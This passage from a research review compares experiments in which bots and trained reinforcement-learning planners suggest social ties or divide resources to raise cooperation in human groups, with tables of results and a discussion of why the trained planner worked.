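|---|---|---|
| No bots or planner | 65% to 36% | 43% |
| Random suggestions | 67% to 68% | 57% |
| Separating defectors from cooperators | 60% to 79% | 61% |
| Only introducing people to cooperators | 70% to 32% | not tested |
| Trained planner | not tested | 78% |

(Without bots, ties could still change slowly in the first experiment, but not at all in the second. McKee and colleagues' groups started at about 70% on average.)

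The trained planner clearly outperformed one version of separation in McKee and colleagues' experiment, but that is not enough to show that separation is generally the worse strategy. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, separation did about as well as the trained planner did in McKee and colleagues'. However, only eight groups tested separation there, and by chance they started with the least cooperation, which left the most room for improvement. They also played twice as many rounds as the groups in McKee and colleagues' experiment, and their bots did not add ties between cooperators.

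### What the trained planner did

The planner nearly always suggested adding a tie between two cooperators who lacked one. For pairs of one cooperator and one defector, it suggested many ties early on and more cuts later. It suggested that defectors cut their ties to each other. McKee and colleagues count how often the planner could have suggested adding or cutting each kind of tie. These counts cover every pair in every round, so they also show how often each kind of pair was tied.

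| Behaviour in the last round | Pairs that were tied | Planner suggested a missing tie | Planner suggested cutting an existing tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 87% | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 39% | 0% | 100% |

The cross-tie ratio was therefore about 0.77, close to the 0.82 in Shirado and colleagues' experiment and far above one half. As this ratio would suggest, defectors earned more than cooperators on average throughout the game. In a group with 12 cooperators and four defectors, these shares imply that a defector would earn more than twice as much as a cooperator. Cooperation rose, although a model in which people copy higher earners would predict that it falls.

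The cooperators were also much more popular, with 6.2 more ties than defectors in the final round (95% interval 5.3 to 7.2). But they were no more likely to be tied to each other than expected from their larger number of ties. The network had a core that was 97% cooperators, as under the extreme popularity rule, and most people on the periphery were defectors.

Cooperation may have risen because people responded to what their neighbours did. In the same group of 16, with the shares in the table, cooperators would make up about 87% of a defector's neighbours and about 78% of a cooperator's. Shirado and colleagues' earlier estimates suggest that this was enough to give a defector an even chance of starting to cooperate, and that few cooperators would start defecting. The planner gave defectors mostly cooperative neighbours without surrounding any cooperator with defectors. This may not work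 everywhere, because the students in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' study did not start cooperating when their neighbours did.

The introductions made by Shirado and Christakis's bots lacked this balance. The bots offered ties to cooperators but did not separate defectors from each other or relieve cooperators who had too many defecting neighbours. In a follow-up experiment, a single bot first helped people cut ties to defectors and offered introductions only to those whose neighbours all cooperated. Cooperation improved, although the bot eventually used more than half of its turns to make introductions.

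### Was it the contact with cooperators?

McKee and colleagues describe their planner as conciliatory and credit its success to an encouraging approach towards defectors. To test this, they wrote a simple planner that imitated the trained one's suggestions using only the round number and what each pair had just done. It worked about as well in 14 new groups, so the trained planner's success did not depend on anything more obscure.

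The researchers also checked whether people cooperated merely because they had more ties. Cooperation fell under a planner that ignored behaviour but produced about as many ties as the trained one. It fell much more steeply under a planner that created as many ties as possible.

None of these tests isolates the effect of contact between defectors and cooperators, because the successful planners also broke up ties between defectors, which the separating planner did not do. Defectors may have changed because they lost their defecting neighbours, and the early introductions may have added little. Testing a planner that splits up defectors but never introduces them to cooperators would help to settle this.

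The training may also have favoured contact with defectors because it raises earnings. McKee and colleagues rewarded the planner partly for the group's total earnings, which, like Bara and colleagues' average payoff, rise with every tie between a cooperator and a defector, even if the defector never changes. People's behaviour under the planner is evidence that cooperation can grow while defectors keep many ties, but the planner's choice of that policy is weaker evidence that it is the best way to get people to cooperate.

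### Planners that allocate resources

Later work has moved from suggesting ties to distributing resources. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, trained a planner to divide a shared resource among people, who could keep what they received or return some of it with interest. The planner was more generous when resources were plentiful. It temporarily gave less to people who kept everything, but they stayed in the group. This produced a larger surplus than dividing the resource without regard to behaviour or strictly according to what each person returned.

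*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this to simulated networks, where the planner can take account of how many ties each player has. The simulated players update their strategies by comparing payoffs. McKee and colleagues' human groups became more cooperative even though defectors earned more, so a planner that succeeds with these simulated players might need a different policy for people. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) analyze the use of such agents mathematically in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*.
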